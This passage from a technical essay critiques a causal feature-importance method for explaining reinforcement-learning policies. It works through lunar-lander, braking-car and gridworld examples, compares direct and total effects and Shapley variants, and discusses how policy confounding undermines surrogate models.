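Wang and colleagues also computed the importance of the previous step's features. These scores were close to the current ones because the state changes little in one step. The exception was the angle during the adjusting phase, when the previous angle was generally more important than the current one. They attribute this to a cascading effect. This makes physical sense because the main engine pushes a tilted lander sideways, so an earlier tilt affects the current speed as well as the current angle.

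### What the causal model adds for the lander

Wang and colleagues say that their results for the lander are similar to those from saliency. The two measures differ only for the two position features and the angle, because only these affect other features, the leg contacts, at the same step. Importance and saliency are the same for the speeds and the angular velocity, so saliency alone would show the rising importance of vertical speed, for example. The landing task is therefore weak evidence that a causal model gives better explanations.

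Even the differences are doubtful, because Wang and colleagues fitted the equations for the leg contacts by linear regression, and a linear equation responds the same way at every height. Suppose the equation raises a leg contact by 0.3 for each radian of tilt (an invented slope). Tilting the lander by 0.06 radians then changes the leg contact from 0 to 0.018, even at step 48, when the lander is still high above the ground. In reality, a small tilt at that height doesn't make either leg touch anything, and the network never received a leg contact of 0.018 in training.

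Wang and colleagues' method gives the angle a higher importance than saliency does, and they take this as a sign that the agent actively manages its landing angle. During free fall, however, any difference between the two methods comes from the linear equation. A classifier that predicts contact from height and angle would avoid most of this problem.

Near the ground, perturbations can also produce impossible states. Lowering the vertical position of a lander on the ground puts it below the surface, and averaging over both perturbation directions includes this state in the score.

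### Which measure produced the curves

Wang and colleagues don't specify the measure, but the lander's curves fit the Q-value-based one better than the action-based one.

Because the lander has four discrete actions, an action-based score would be zero at most steps and jump wherever a perturbation changed the chosen action. The size of those jumps would depend strongly on δ, as it does for the car. But the lander's curves changed only slightly when Wang and colleagues varied δ, as you would expect if the score were based on Q-values.

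Their explanations also fit Q-values better. They describe a high vertical speed as dangerous and a change in horizontal position as likely to spoil the landing, which are both claims about the outcome. According to Gymnasium, the reward depends on the lander's distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contacts, plus 100 points for a safe landing or minus 100 for a crash. Most of the features that stand out in the three vectors therefore affect the reward directly. Like pests in the irrigation task, which affect the harvest but not the watering, these features could score highly even where changing them wouldn't make the policy choose another engine.

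If the curves do show Q-values, the vector for step 216 is evidence that a small change in the lander's horizontal position would change the expected reward a lot, but not that the policy chose this engine because of that position.

Differences between actions are more meaningful in a continuous version of the lander, because the action consists of two throttle settings. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a counterfactual method tested on such a lander. Some differences still don't matter, because the main engine stays off at any setting below 0. Changing its setting from −0.8 to −0.2 counts as a difference of 0.6 but doesn't affect the flight.

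### A prediction or a story told afterwards

The phases look like an explanation fitted to the curves afterwards. Wang and colleagues noticed three peaks and then described what the lander was doing at each one. They report no predictions made before they computed the scores, and the curves and all three vectors come from a single landing.

It is easy to explain almost any pattern this way. If vertical speed had been most important during free fall, we could have said that the lander was picking up speed and had to control it early. If the angle had been most important at touchdown, we could have said that a tilted lander might tip over. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents and found that the explanations are often unfalsifiable and can be highly subjective. They recommend treating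 the maps as a tool for exploration. That advice applies here because most of the lander's scores are the same as saliency.

The phase story still yields predictions. Each landing starts with a random push. If the angle matters early because the lander has to cancel its sideways motion, it should matter less in landings that start with a weak push. Vertical speed should also become more important as the lander gets closer to the ground, whatever the step number.

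To test this explanation fairly, you would define the phases by events such as the first leg contact and write down the expected ranking of features for each phase before computing the vectors for a new set of landings. The explanation would fail if, for example, vertical speed were just as important high in the air as near the ground.

### Rules for reading a vector

Scores are comparable only if they use the same δ in absolute numbers. Setting δ to 1% of the range does not guarantee this, because the range can change. Version 3 of Gymnasium's lander widened the declared range of the angle from ±π to ±2π and that of the speeds from ±5 to ±10, which doubled a 1% δ from 3.6 to 7.2 degrees for the angle and from 0.1 to 0.2 for the speeds. The declared range can also be much wider than what the policy encounters. For horizontal position it is ±2.5, but the episode ends once the lander leaves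 the screen at ±1.

Ranking features by importance requires checking their units first. One unit of horizontal speed in the lander's state corresponds to 5 distance units per second, while one unit of vertical speed corresponds to 7.5. If both have a score of 1, horizontal speed is 1.5 times as important per distance unit per second. Scaling each score by the feature's declared range would leave the two scores equal, because both speeds have the same declared range. The spread of each feature in the recorded trajectories is usually a better scale, because it shows how much the feature varies in practice. Scaling by spread slightly changes the ranking's meaning, because it then measures how much each feature's typical variation matters.

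An importance of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the policy ignores the feature. Wang and colleagues warn that a perturbation may be too small to change the action, but a larger perturbation δ doesn't always help. If radiation (D) is 0.5 and humidity (H) is 0.625, then D² − 0.4H is zero, and the irrigation policy releases no water whatever the crop weighs. Crop weight therefore has a direct effect of zero in that state for every δ, although it is part of the policy's formula.

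A lower limit on the action can also make several scores zero. The formula gives a negative amount of water whenever D² is less than 0.4H. At a humidity of 0.5, this happens when radiation is below about 0.45, which is the case on about 45% of days with that humidity. If the system treats negative amounts as zero, small changes to humidity, crop weight or radiation usually don't change the action on those days. Only zeros across many varied states suggest that a policy ignores a feature, and even then the feature might matter in states that the trajectories don't include.

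An importance vector describes the policy in one state, and it can differ in another. In the state from the paper, crop weight has about twice the direct effect of humidity. In an invented state with a humidity of 0.6, a crop weight of 0.9 and a radiation of 0.5, the direct effects under the same policy are −1.09 for humidity, 0.03 for crop weight and 2.73 for radiation. Crop weight barely matters in this state because the policy releases almost no water for it to scale up or down.

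Averages, by contrast, can hide individual cases. Wang and colleagues simulated a hiring process in their paper on path-specific importance and found that gender had little effect on the decision for more than 80% of applicants. But for one applicant they examined, the unfair paths from gender to the decision had scores similar to those of the other paths. For a policy, it makes sense to report the spread of each feature's scores across states alongside the average.

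## Deciding whether effects through other features should count

Counting effects through other features barely changes the scores for the irrigation policy, where the path runs through crop weight, but it raises one feature's score for the braking car from zero to the highest in the vector. Wang and colleagues present the car as evidence that their measure is more meaningful than saliency, so it is a good case for deciding whether the score should include these effects.

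### The braking-car experiment

The car starts from rest and has to reach an obstacle as quickly as possible without hitting it. Its state consists of its speed, the distance covered (X) and the distance left (D). The best policy switches from full acceleration to full braking when D falls to v²/(2e), the distance the car needs to stop from its top speed v when its acceleration is limited to e. The printed formula has the inequality reversed, which would make the car start by backing away from the obstacle.

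The policy uses only D, but the causal graph has an arrow from X to D because D equals the goal's position minus X. The table shows the peak scores around the switch to braking. The saliency of D is not in the paper but follows from the policy.

| Variable | Importance | Saliency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance covered (X) | 0.502 | 0 |
| Distance left (D) | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| Distance covered, one step earlier | 0.502 | not defined |
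| Distance left, one step earlier | 0 | not defined |

The three importance scores are equal because any variable that shifts D by the full δ gets the same peak score. Crossing the threshold changes the acceleration by 2e, and only one of the two perturbation directions crosses it, so the average score is e/δ. The equal scores therefore don't show that X and D play similar roles in the policy.

The last two rows are odd. If the car had been a meter further along one step earlier, it would be about a meter further along now, whether you describe its position by distance covered or distance left. But the graph carries the position forward only through X. The earlier D has an arrow to the earlier action but none to the current D, so it scores zero. The choice of arrows therefore determines which of the two descriptions is scored as having an effect.

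### An effect or a definition

Wang and colleagues treat X as the cause of D, and their simulator computes D by subtracting X from the goal's position. Computing D this way doesn't alone make X a cause of D, since a programmer could instead compute X from D.

Suppose X is the car's position and D is its actual distance to the obstacle. If the obstacle is fixed, moving the car 3 meters forward is the same event as shortening the distance by 3 meters. The equation relating X and D is then a definition, and no mechanism connects them. You can say that X drives the policy, but you can equally say that D does, because both describe the car's position.

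Now suppose D is a sensor reading. The car's position causes this reading, and the reading can be wrong while the position stays the same. But in a real car, X would probably be a reading too, perhaps from an odometer. The position would then cause both readings, and neither would cause the other. In that graph, the odometer reading has an importance of zero, and the 0.502 belongs to the position, which is not one of the policy's inputs, like precipitation in the irrigation problem.

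This graph seems better for a real car. It correctly shows that moving the car changes the action, without crediting an instrument that the policy ignores.

### The case for total effects

The main argument for total effects is that real changes rarely affect one feature alone. A farmer who asks how a more humid day would have changed the irrigation wants an answer that includes the crop's response to the humidity. Holding crop weight fixed leaves that response out.

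Looking only at direct effects can also hide the origin of a decision. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, point out that root causes such as genetic markers then get no credit if all their influence runs through other features. The same is true of X if you accept its arrow to D. X has no direct effect, but the car would have braked earlier if it had been further along.

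Wang and colleagues argue for same-step arrows by pointing to invalid states. Their argument also supports total effects, because changing X alone creates an invalid state in which the two distances don't add up to the length of the track.

### The case for direct effects

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes an object's true features from an algorithm's inputs. The two normally have the same values, but they are separate variables. You can find out what the algorithm responds to by intervening on one input and leaving the others unchanged. You don't need to know how the true features affect one another, because the inputs determine the output regardless of those effects.

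On this view, an arrow from X to D describes the road and has no place in an explanation of the network.

An invented example with two policies for the same track shows why this matters for debugging. The track is 200 meters long, with an obstacle at the end. The car's top speed is 10 meters per second, and its acceleration and braking are limited to 1 meter per second squared, so it needs 50 meters to stop from top speed. One policy brakes when the distance left, D, falls to 50 meters. The other brakes when the distance covered, X, reaches 150 meters. The policies behave identically on this track, and the total effect of X is the same for both. If someone moves the obstacle 20 meters closer, the policy that uses D still stops in time, but the one that uses X hits the obstacle at about 6.3 meters per second. Measuring direct effects would expose this difference beforehand, because X has a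 direct effect only in the dangerous policy.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither approach is right in general. An explanation can be true to the model, crediting only the inputs the model uses, or true to the data, also reflecting the relationships among the features. A rejected loan applicant needs to know how the bank's particular model works, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the biology, which many different models might fit equally well.

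Total effects don't fit neatly into either category. Chen and colleagues use "true to the data" to mean following correlations, while a total effect includes only influence along the arrows in a causal graph. If the position causes both readings, the odometer is perfectly correlated with D but has no total effect on the action.

### What a faulty sensor shows

Take the policy that uses D, and suppose the car has covered 148 meters and has 52 left. Four different events could change its inputs by 3 meters:

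| Event | X | D | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car is really 3 meters further along | 151 | 49 | brakes |
| The odometer reads 3 meters too much | 151 | 52 | still accelerates |
| The distance sensor reads 3 meters too little | 148 | 49 | brakes |
| Someone moves the obstacle 3 meters closer | 148 | 49 | brakes |

The total effect of X predicts the first row correctly and the odometer fault wrongly, while its direct effect does the opposite. The total and direct effects of D are equal and predict the last two rows correctly.

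The argument about real changes therefore holds when the car has moved but not when an instrument is broken. Separating inputs from true features gives the right answer for both instrument faults, but someone who looked only at the direct effect of X would conclude that moving the car forward makes no difference.

The argument about invalid states is much weaker here. The readings 148 and 49 don't add up to 200, but a faulty sensor produces this input, and the policy still has to act on it. If the sensor always reads 3 meters too low, the car stops 3 meters short, and if it always reads 3 meters too high, the car starts braking with 47 meters left and hits the obstacle at about 2.4 meters per second. A safety engineer would want to test these "impossible" states. However, a neural network may still respond erratically to inputs unlike its training data, so its response to them is weak evidence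 about how it drives with working sensors.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

X and D each get the full 0.502, although both scores describe the same influence. Shapley values avoid this double counting by dividing a fixed total among the features.

The total is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. You start with no features known and set them to their actual values one at a time. Each feature's contribution is the resulting change in the expected output. Because that change depends on what is already known, you average it over all possible orders:

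φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

n is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the expected output when the features in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

The formula doesn't specify what the unknown features do in the meantime, and the dispute over direct and total effects reappears there:

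- Marginal Shapley values draw the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones. They include only direct effects.
- Conditional Shapley values draw them from cases that match the known features, so they follow correlations.
- Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced, draw them from their distribution after an intervention on the known features. They follow the arrows.

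Janzing and colleagues show the problem with conditional Shapley values in a simple example. Two features are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the ignored feature gets a conditional value of 1/4 and a marginal value of 0.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. The conditional version gave credit to body mass index even though the model never received it. They note that this can help detect bias, since a model may rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its designers left out.

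They also tested marginal and conditional values in the loan and gene examples. For the loans, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set as many as ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when you set that feature to the average. The test doesn't account for the other features that a real applicant would probably change by raising their income.

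For the genes, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few features from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. They also found that fitting an Elastic Net model, which spreads its weights over correlated features, largely achieves the same effect without conditional values. Some of the disagreement about explanations may therefore be about which model to fit.

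### Direct and indirect shares

Heskes and colleagues split each feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the expected output when you set the feature to its actual value but keep the previous distribution of the unknown features. The indirect part is the further change once that distribution responds to the intervention.

The car's policy shows how the split works, again with invented numbers. Suppose the car accelerates at 1 for three quarters of the recorded steps and brakes at −1 for the rest, so its average acceleration is 0.5. Early in the drive it accelerates at 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide. With an arrow from X to D, the shares are:

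| Version | X | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0 | 0.5, all direct |
| Causal, averaged over both orders | 0.25, all indirect | 0.25, all direct |
| Causal, with causes always set before their effects | 0.5, all indirect | 0 |

In the middle row, whichever distance comes first gets the whole 0.5, because knowing one determines the other. Averaging over the two orders gives each distance 0.25. Conditional values would also be 0.25 each, but they would stay the same if the arrow were reversed. The causal versions would give X nothing if the arrow were reversed or if the car's position caused both readings.

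The choice between the two causal versions depends on what you want to emphasize. Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict bike rentals and compared two days with temperatures of about 13°C, one in October and one in December. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Values that put causes first attributed them mostly to season. Averaging over all orders divided the credit between season and temperature, which reflects that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

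Putting causes first suits features with a clear order in time, but the result can depend on an arrow that represents no causal effect. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When it returns 1, each feature gets a credit of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from one feature to the other reduces the first feature's credit to 0 and raises the second's to 1/2.

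Shapley values have another advantage for the car. Far from the threshold, a small perturbation gives D an importance of zero, even though D is the only feature the policy uses. Its marginal Shapley value there is 0.5, because it is measured against the average drive rather than a slightly different distance. But the score then depends on which drives are in the data. If they included more braking, the same acceleration in the same state would get a larger score.

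### What the explanation is about

Besides choosing which paths count, you have to choose which output to explain. Beechey and colleagues' distinction between behavior, outcomes and predictions shows why this matters. In their example, a vehicle follows road signs that show the direction and distance to its destination. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each move loses 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second.

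Suppose the vehicle follows the direction, ignores the distance, and turns at random if it can't see the direction. The Shapley values are then:

| What is explained | First junction: direction, distance | Second junction: direction, distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavior (probability of the turn it takes) | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Outcome (return it actually earns) | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Prediction (estimate of that return) | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

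At the first junction, the direction determines the turn but has no effect on the return, because both routes are equally long. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map, so its expected return would fall from 9 to 4 if it could not observe the direction. The distance never affects what the vehicle does, yet it gets credit for the prediction because it helps an observer tell the junctions apart.

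The behavior row requires knowing how the vehicle acts when it can't see part of the sign. Beechey and colleagues usually estimate this with conditional values, which give direction and distance 0.25 each at the first junction because the right arrow and the 10 miles always appear together, so either is enough to identify the turn. They prefer conditional values because marginal values can involve undefined states, and because trained networks tend to use every input at least a little. For a vehicle known to ignore the distance, though, the 0.25 would lead an engineer to investigate the wrong input. They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms.

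*Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains another quantity, the difference in Q-value between the best action and an alternative. This difference resembles the Q-value gap that separates decisive features from features like crop pests.

### Features that matter only together

Changing one feature at a time misses some influences, whether or not we count the feature's effects on other features. Suppose a policy brakes only if a camera and a radar both detect an obstacle (this example is not from a source). Each sensor detects an obstacle half the time, independently of the other. The table shows whether flipping one sensor changes the action, and the Shapley values for braking.

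| Camera | Radar | Brakes | Flip camera | Flip radar | Shapley, camera | Shapley, radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | no | no change | no change | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | no | no change | change | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | change | change | 3/8 | 3/8 |

In the first row, the importance vector would be zero for both sensors, although flipping both would make the car brake. Redundant features cause the same problem. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members, where any two parties have a majority. If all three vote in favor, no single party can change the result by switching sides, so changing one vote at a time gives every party an importance of zero, while the Shapley value of each is 1/3.

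Shapley values give credit for joint influence but don't distinguish it from separate influence. A policy that added a quarter to the braking force for each sensor that detected something would also give −1/8 to each sensor in the first row.

To find joint effects, you can change two features together and subtract the two separate changes:

interaction = Δᵢⱼ − Δᵢ − Δⱼ

Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the changes in the action when you perturb feature i or j alone, and Δᵢⱼ is the change when you perturb both. In the first row of the table, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For the irrigation policy, when humidity is 0.625 and crop weight and radiation are both 0.5, raising crop weight by 0.1 has no direct effect. Raising radiation by 0.1 adds 0.183 units of water, and raising both adds 0.213, so the interaction is about 0.03. The same calculation works for total effects if you let the other features respond.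 The lunar lander's eight features make 28 pairs, which is manageable, but testing pairs still misses effects that need three features to change.

### Causes without a perturbation size

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) also uses a structural causal model, but to find the causes of a decision instead of measuring how far the action moves. It starts from a definition by Halpern and Pearl. Roughly, a feature's value is a weak cause of a decision if changing it, possibly along with some other variables (the witness set), could have led to a different decision, and changing the witness set alone would not have. An actual cause is a weak cause with no smaller part that is also a weak cause.

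The responsibility of a cause is

ρ = 1 / (1 + |W|)

where |W| is the number of variables in the witness set. When neither sensor detects anything, the camera's 0 is a cause of not braking, with the radar as its witness. Changing both readings makes the car brake, while changing only the radar's does not. The camera's responsibility is therefore 1/2, and so is the radar's. When only the camera detects something, the radar has a responsibility of 1 and the camera has none.

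Nashed and colleagues' algorithm, MeanRESP, averages such scores over many witness sets and can also score groups of variables. The two sensors together need no witness, so the formula gives the pair a responsibility of 1. But keeping only actual causes would remove the pair, because each sensor is already a cause by itself. Detecting joint effects would therefore require looking at the scores before filtering. Checking every group soon takes a lot of computation, so they also provide a version based on random samples, which can miss a cause but never reports a variable that isn't a cause.

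They distinguish four types of explanation, based on state features, rewards, transition probabilities, or the values of future states. In their case study, a robot can reach several goals and may need repairs on the way. At one location it moves left, and each type of explanation identifies different causes:

| Type of explanation | Causes of moving left |
| --- | --- |
| State features | The robot's location (0.60) and the fact that it isn't at a repair station or in danger |
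| Rewards | The rewards at goal 3 (0.55) and goal 1 (0.30) |
| Transitions | The probabilities of where it ends up after moving right (0.66) or left (0.56) |
| Future values | The path to goal 1, which contributes most to the expected reward |

The row for state features comes from a version in which repairs are rewarded, while in the other rows they are penalized. When Nashed and colleagues rewarded repairs in the reward analysis too, goal 1 stopped being a cause, because the robot planned to collect the repair reward repeatedly. This revealed that the objective was badly designed, and an importance vector over state features has no entry for such a flaw. However, the analysis needs a planner with explicit rewards and transition probabilities. Nashed and colleagues say such questions can't be answered usefully for a policy that is only a neural network.

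Their causal model doesn't settle the dispute over direct and total effects either. Its graph for state features has no arrows between the features, so the distance covered by the braking car would not be a cause of braking. Two methods based on structural causal models can give different results for the same feature because they use different graphs.

### Choosing by purpose

The best choice depends on which change you want to predict.

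Direct effects are the right choice for debugging a network. They show which inputs the network responds to, what a sensor fault would do, and whether the network relies on a shortcut such as the distance covered on one track. You can compute them by querying the real policy, without a causal graph. Joint changes are also needed if the sensors provide overlapping information.

Total effects are the right measure for predicting how the policy will behave when the world changes, such as on a wetter day or after a car has moved, provided that the graph is correct and includes the features that would respond. If the change is to something outside the policy's inputs, such as rain, the intervention should be on that variable. Checking whether a decision depends on a sensitive attribute requires both the direct and total effects, since a policy can ignore the attribute itself and still respond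 to its consequences.

Reporting both numbers is sensible even when the purpose is clear, because direct and indirect effects can partly cancel and a single score hides this. Comparing the two also shows how much of a result depends on the causal graph. For D, both numbers are 0.502, so the arrow between X and D makes no difference to its score. For X, they are 0 and 0.502, so all of its importance depends on that arrow.

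## Checking the result in gridworlds and simulators

An importance vector amounts to a set of predictions about what a policy would do, and the most direct way to check them is to run the policy. Wang and colleagues did not test their method in a gridworld. In their four test problems (irrigation, the braking car, Blackjack and the lunar lander), they compared their scores with saliency and with what seemed reasonable for the task, but not with the true effect of each change. They left benchmarks to future work.

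A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. You can list all its states, query the real policy in each one and find the true effect of every change, so you know what the importance vector should be. Blackjack would have allowed this too, since it has only 280 states in which the player must decide (18 hard totals and 10 soft ones, each with ten possible dealer's cards; this count is not in the paper). A gridworld's rules of movement are also obvious, so mistakes in the fitted equations are easy to spot.

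### Finding the true effects

For direct effects, the test takes four steps:

1. List the states and store the policy's action in each one, or its action probabilities if it is stochastic.
2. For each state, change one feature at a time to each of its other values and look up the action in the changed state. The share of these changes that alter the action is the feature's true effect.
3. Make exactly the same changes in the fitted model and compute the same share.
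4. Compare the two vectors by size (the average gap between their entries) and by rank (how often they put the same feature first). Keep the states that the trajectories visited separate from the rest.

Step 2 needs no new queries, because every changed state is already on the list.

Testing the effects a feature has through other features also requires the simulator. The experimenter resets it to the recorded state with one feature changed, lets it update whatever depends on that feature, and then lets the policy continue from there. If the simulator is random, the original and changed runs should use the same random numbers.

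### Two rules that fit one trajectory

The following example and its numbers come from no source. On a 5×5 grid, an agent starts at (0, 0), moves right until x = 4 and then moves up to the goal at (4, 4). Its state consists of x, y and a step counter t. One run contains eight decisions:

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 3) |
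| Action | right | right | right | right | up | up | up | up |

The rule "up if x is 4, otherwise right" fits all eight decisions, and so does "up if t is at least 4, otherwise right". Recording more runs doesn't help distinguish them, because with a deterministic grid and policy, every run is the same.

Now fit a linear equation for the action, with up as 1 and right as 0. In all eight records t equals x + y, so you can add any multiple of t − x − y to the equation without changing a single prediction. These three equations fit equally well, and if you round their output to the nearest action, each one gets all eight decisions right:

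| Fitted equation | Importance of x | Importance of y | Importance of t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.23 + 0.23x + 0.14y | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 |
| −0.23 − 0.09y + 0.23t | 0 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| −0.23 + 0.11x + 0.02y + 0.12t | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

When many equations fit equally well, common least-squares software returns the one with the smallest coefficients, which here is the third. That equation ranks t first even if the policy uses only x. A neural network would also end up with one of many possible fits, depending on details such as its starting weights.

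The confidence score that Wang and colleagues propose could flag states unlike the training data. Here it would have to flag every state made by changing a single feature, since each one breaks the equation t = x + y and so isn't in the records.

Querying the policy settles the matter. At (4, 0) with t = 4, both rules choose up. Setting x to 3 changes the action to right under the rule based on x, but not under the rule based on t. You can test t in the same way from the step before:

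| Recorded state | Change | Policy uses x | Policy uses t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 0), t = 4, up | x to 3 | right (changed) | up (unchanged) |
| (3, 0), t = 3, right | t to 4 | right (unchanged) | up (changed) |

Both changes lead to the same state, (3, 0) with t = 4, so we can answer both questions with a single query. The agent could reach this state by losing a step on the way. Setting t to 3 at (4, 0) would also distinguish the rules, but no agent can reach that cell in three moves.

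If the agent can move in four directions and stays put when it runs into a wall, it could reach 100 combinations of cell and counter within the first eight decisions, excluding the goal. The two rules disagree in 70 of them. The trajectory contains 8 combinations, all from the 30 where the rules agree.

### Resetting the grid

The reset test places the agent at (1, 0) at t = 2, when it should be at (2, 0), and lets it continue. Under the rule based on x, the agent moves right three more times, turns upward one step late and reaches the goal. Under the rule based on t, it turns upward at t = 4 as usual, but it is only at x = 3, so it moves up the wrong column and never reaches the goal.

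In the second case, the policy is faulty because the earlier position has no effect on its action at t = 4. A temporal importance of zero is therefore correct.

A fitted model can also get this test wrong. In the records, the next value of x is always the smaller of t + 1 and 4. An equation that predicts the next x from the counter t alone therefore fits perfectly, but it would move the agent from (1, 0) to (3, 0) in one step. Drawing the causal graph by hand prevents this error, because a counter clearly doesn't move the agent, so the arrow from the counter to x can be left out. The graph doesn't help with the action, because every state feature has an arrow to the action.

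### Good predictions from the wrong feature

A surrogate imitates the policy, and researchers in imitation learning have run into the same problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a brake light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver's braking well but fails when the network itself drives.

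"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduces imitators' reliance on the wrong features by adding the previous action to their inputs in several control tasks, including the Atari game Pong. All the imitators had almost no error on held-out recordings. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input had the lower held-out loss but scored worse when it played. Testing a surrogate on held-out trajectories is therefore worth doing for other reasons, but it doesn't show that the surrogate relies on the right features.

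One of their remedies is to choose states where the candidate explanations disagree and ask the expert what to do there. The query at (3, 0) with t = 4 is an example. Querying a trained policy is much easier than querying their expert, who may be a human driver whom nobody wants to put in danger.

### Policy confounding

Trained agents do pick up shortcuts like the step counter. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a gridworld called Watch the Time that closely resembles the example above. The agent receives its location and the time step. Once the agent always takes the same path, the time step alone is enough to choose the best action. The paper uses this gridworld as an illustration and doesn't train an agent on it.

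They call the general phenomenon policy confounding. A policy affects which states the agent visits, so it can create correlations between features that the environment itself doesn't impose. Formally, let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent takes into account. The policy π confounds it if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same holds for the prediction of the next state. The left side is the expected reward when you see Φ(s) in the policy's own runs. The right side is the reward when you set Φ(s) by fiat and allow every state that matches it, including states the policy never visits.

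They trained agents in three gridworlds, and then tested each agent in a variant that forced it off its usual path:

- In Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start tells the agent which of two goals to go to. The agent can remember the signal. In the test, ice in the middle of the maze pushes it from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse.
- In Key2Door, the agent fetches a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. In the test, it starts near the door without the key.
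- In Diversion, the agent crosses a grid with two rows and always takes the top one. In the test, an obstacle forces it into the bottom row.

One set of agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the policy using only data collected by the current policy. In all three gridworlds, their test results improved at first, then got worse as the agents settled on one path. In the maze, an agent that always goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one no longer needs to remember the signal, because its location reveals the color. When the ice moves it to the other path, it therefore heads for the wrong goal.

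Deep Q-network (DQN) agents performed optimally in both versions. They learn from a buffer of past experience that includes data from earlier policies. Cutting the buffer from 100,000 experiences to 10,000 brought the problem back. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the problem in Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

Suau and colleagues also tested one feature directly. In each cell of the maze, they switched the remembered signal from green to purple, kept the real policy's other inputs the same, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong effect in the top right cell, near the goals. After 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start. This saliency test used the real policy and a change big enough to matter, and it is the best evidence in their paper that the agents had stopped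 using the signal.

In an importance vector, a wrong score can fit the same data as the correct one. On the trained agent's usual paths, the signal and the location always occur together, so a surrogate fitted to those trajectories could give the signal any score, even though its true direct effect there is zero. Wang and colleagues record their trajectories from a policy that has finished training, when the paths usually vary least.

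A fairly easy way around this is to collect states from earlier versions of the policy, or from runs with some random actions, and record what the finished policy would do in each. You can fit the environment's equations to the transitions from all of these runs, since the rules of the grid don't depend on how the actions were chosen.

### How rare the informative cases are

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) quantifies the lack of data. In its version of Key2Door, the state includes a feature that shows whether the agent has the key, and the agent starts at location 2 of a corridor numbered from 0 to 6. Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to location 6. If it chooses the best action 90% of the time, this rises to 99.9%. Visits without the key, which are the only ones that show whether the agent uses the key feature, therefore almost disappear from the data before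 training ends.

Suau's main finding is that the training signal affects how well agents cope with this. Training on Q-values treats a visit to location 6 with the key and a visit without it by their rewards alone. The alternative is the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of all the states that the agent treats as the same. For an agent that takes only its location into account, the figures for moving right at location 6 are:

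| Policy | Q-value with key | Q-value without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| Best action 90% of the time | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the common case becomes more frequent, its advantage shrinks towards zero and it stops driving the updates, while the rare case's advantage stays large.

In experiments with ten random seeds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in all three gridworlds, both on and off their usual paths, while those trained on Q-values failed off their usual paths. Larger batches of data helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in Frozen T-Maze.

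The agents in the 2023 experiments failed even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau suspects the cause is a standard step that rescales the advantages in each batch, and the PPO agents did fail again with that step switched on. *Breaking Habits* makes no claims about larger environments. Its three gridworlds were designed to provoke this failure, so they can't show how common it is elsewhere. *Deep SPI* (2025) reports another gridworld that PPO alone doesn't solve.

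By the end of training in the maze, the Q-value agent always took the same path for each signal, while the advantage agent kept using many different paths. The advantage agent's trajectories should therefore be better for fitting a causal model, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### Planting a wrong dependence and looking for it

Comparing the importance vector with the true effects shows whether the vector describes the policy correctly, but not whether the policy relies on the right features. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) tests the latter by setting features to other values and measuring the loss of reward.

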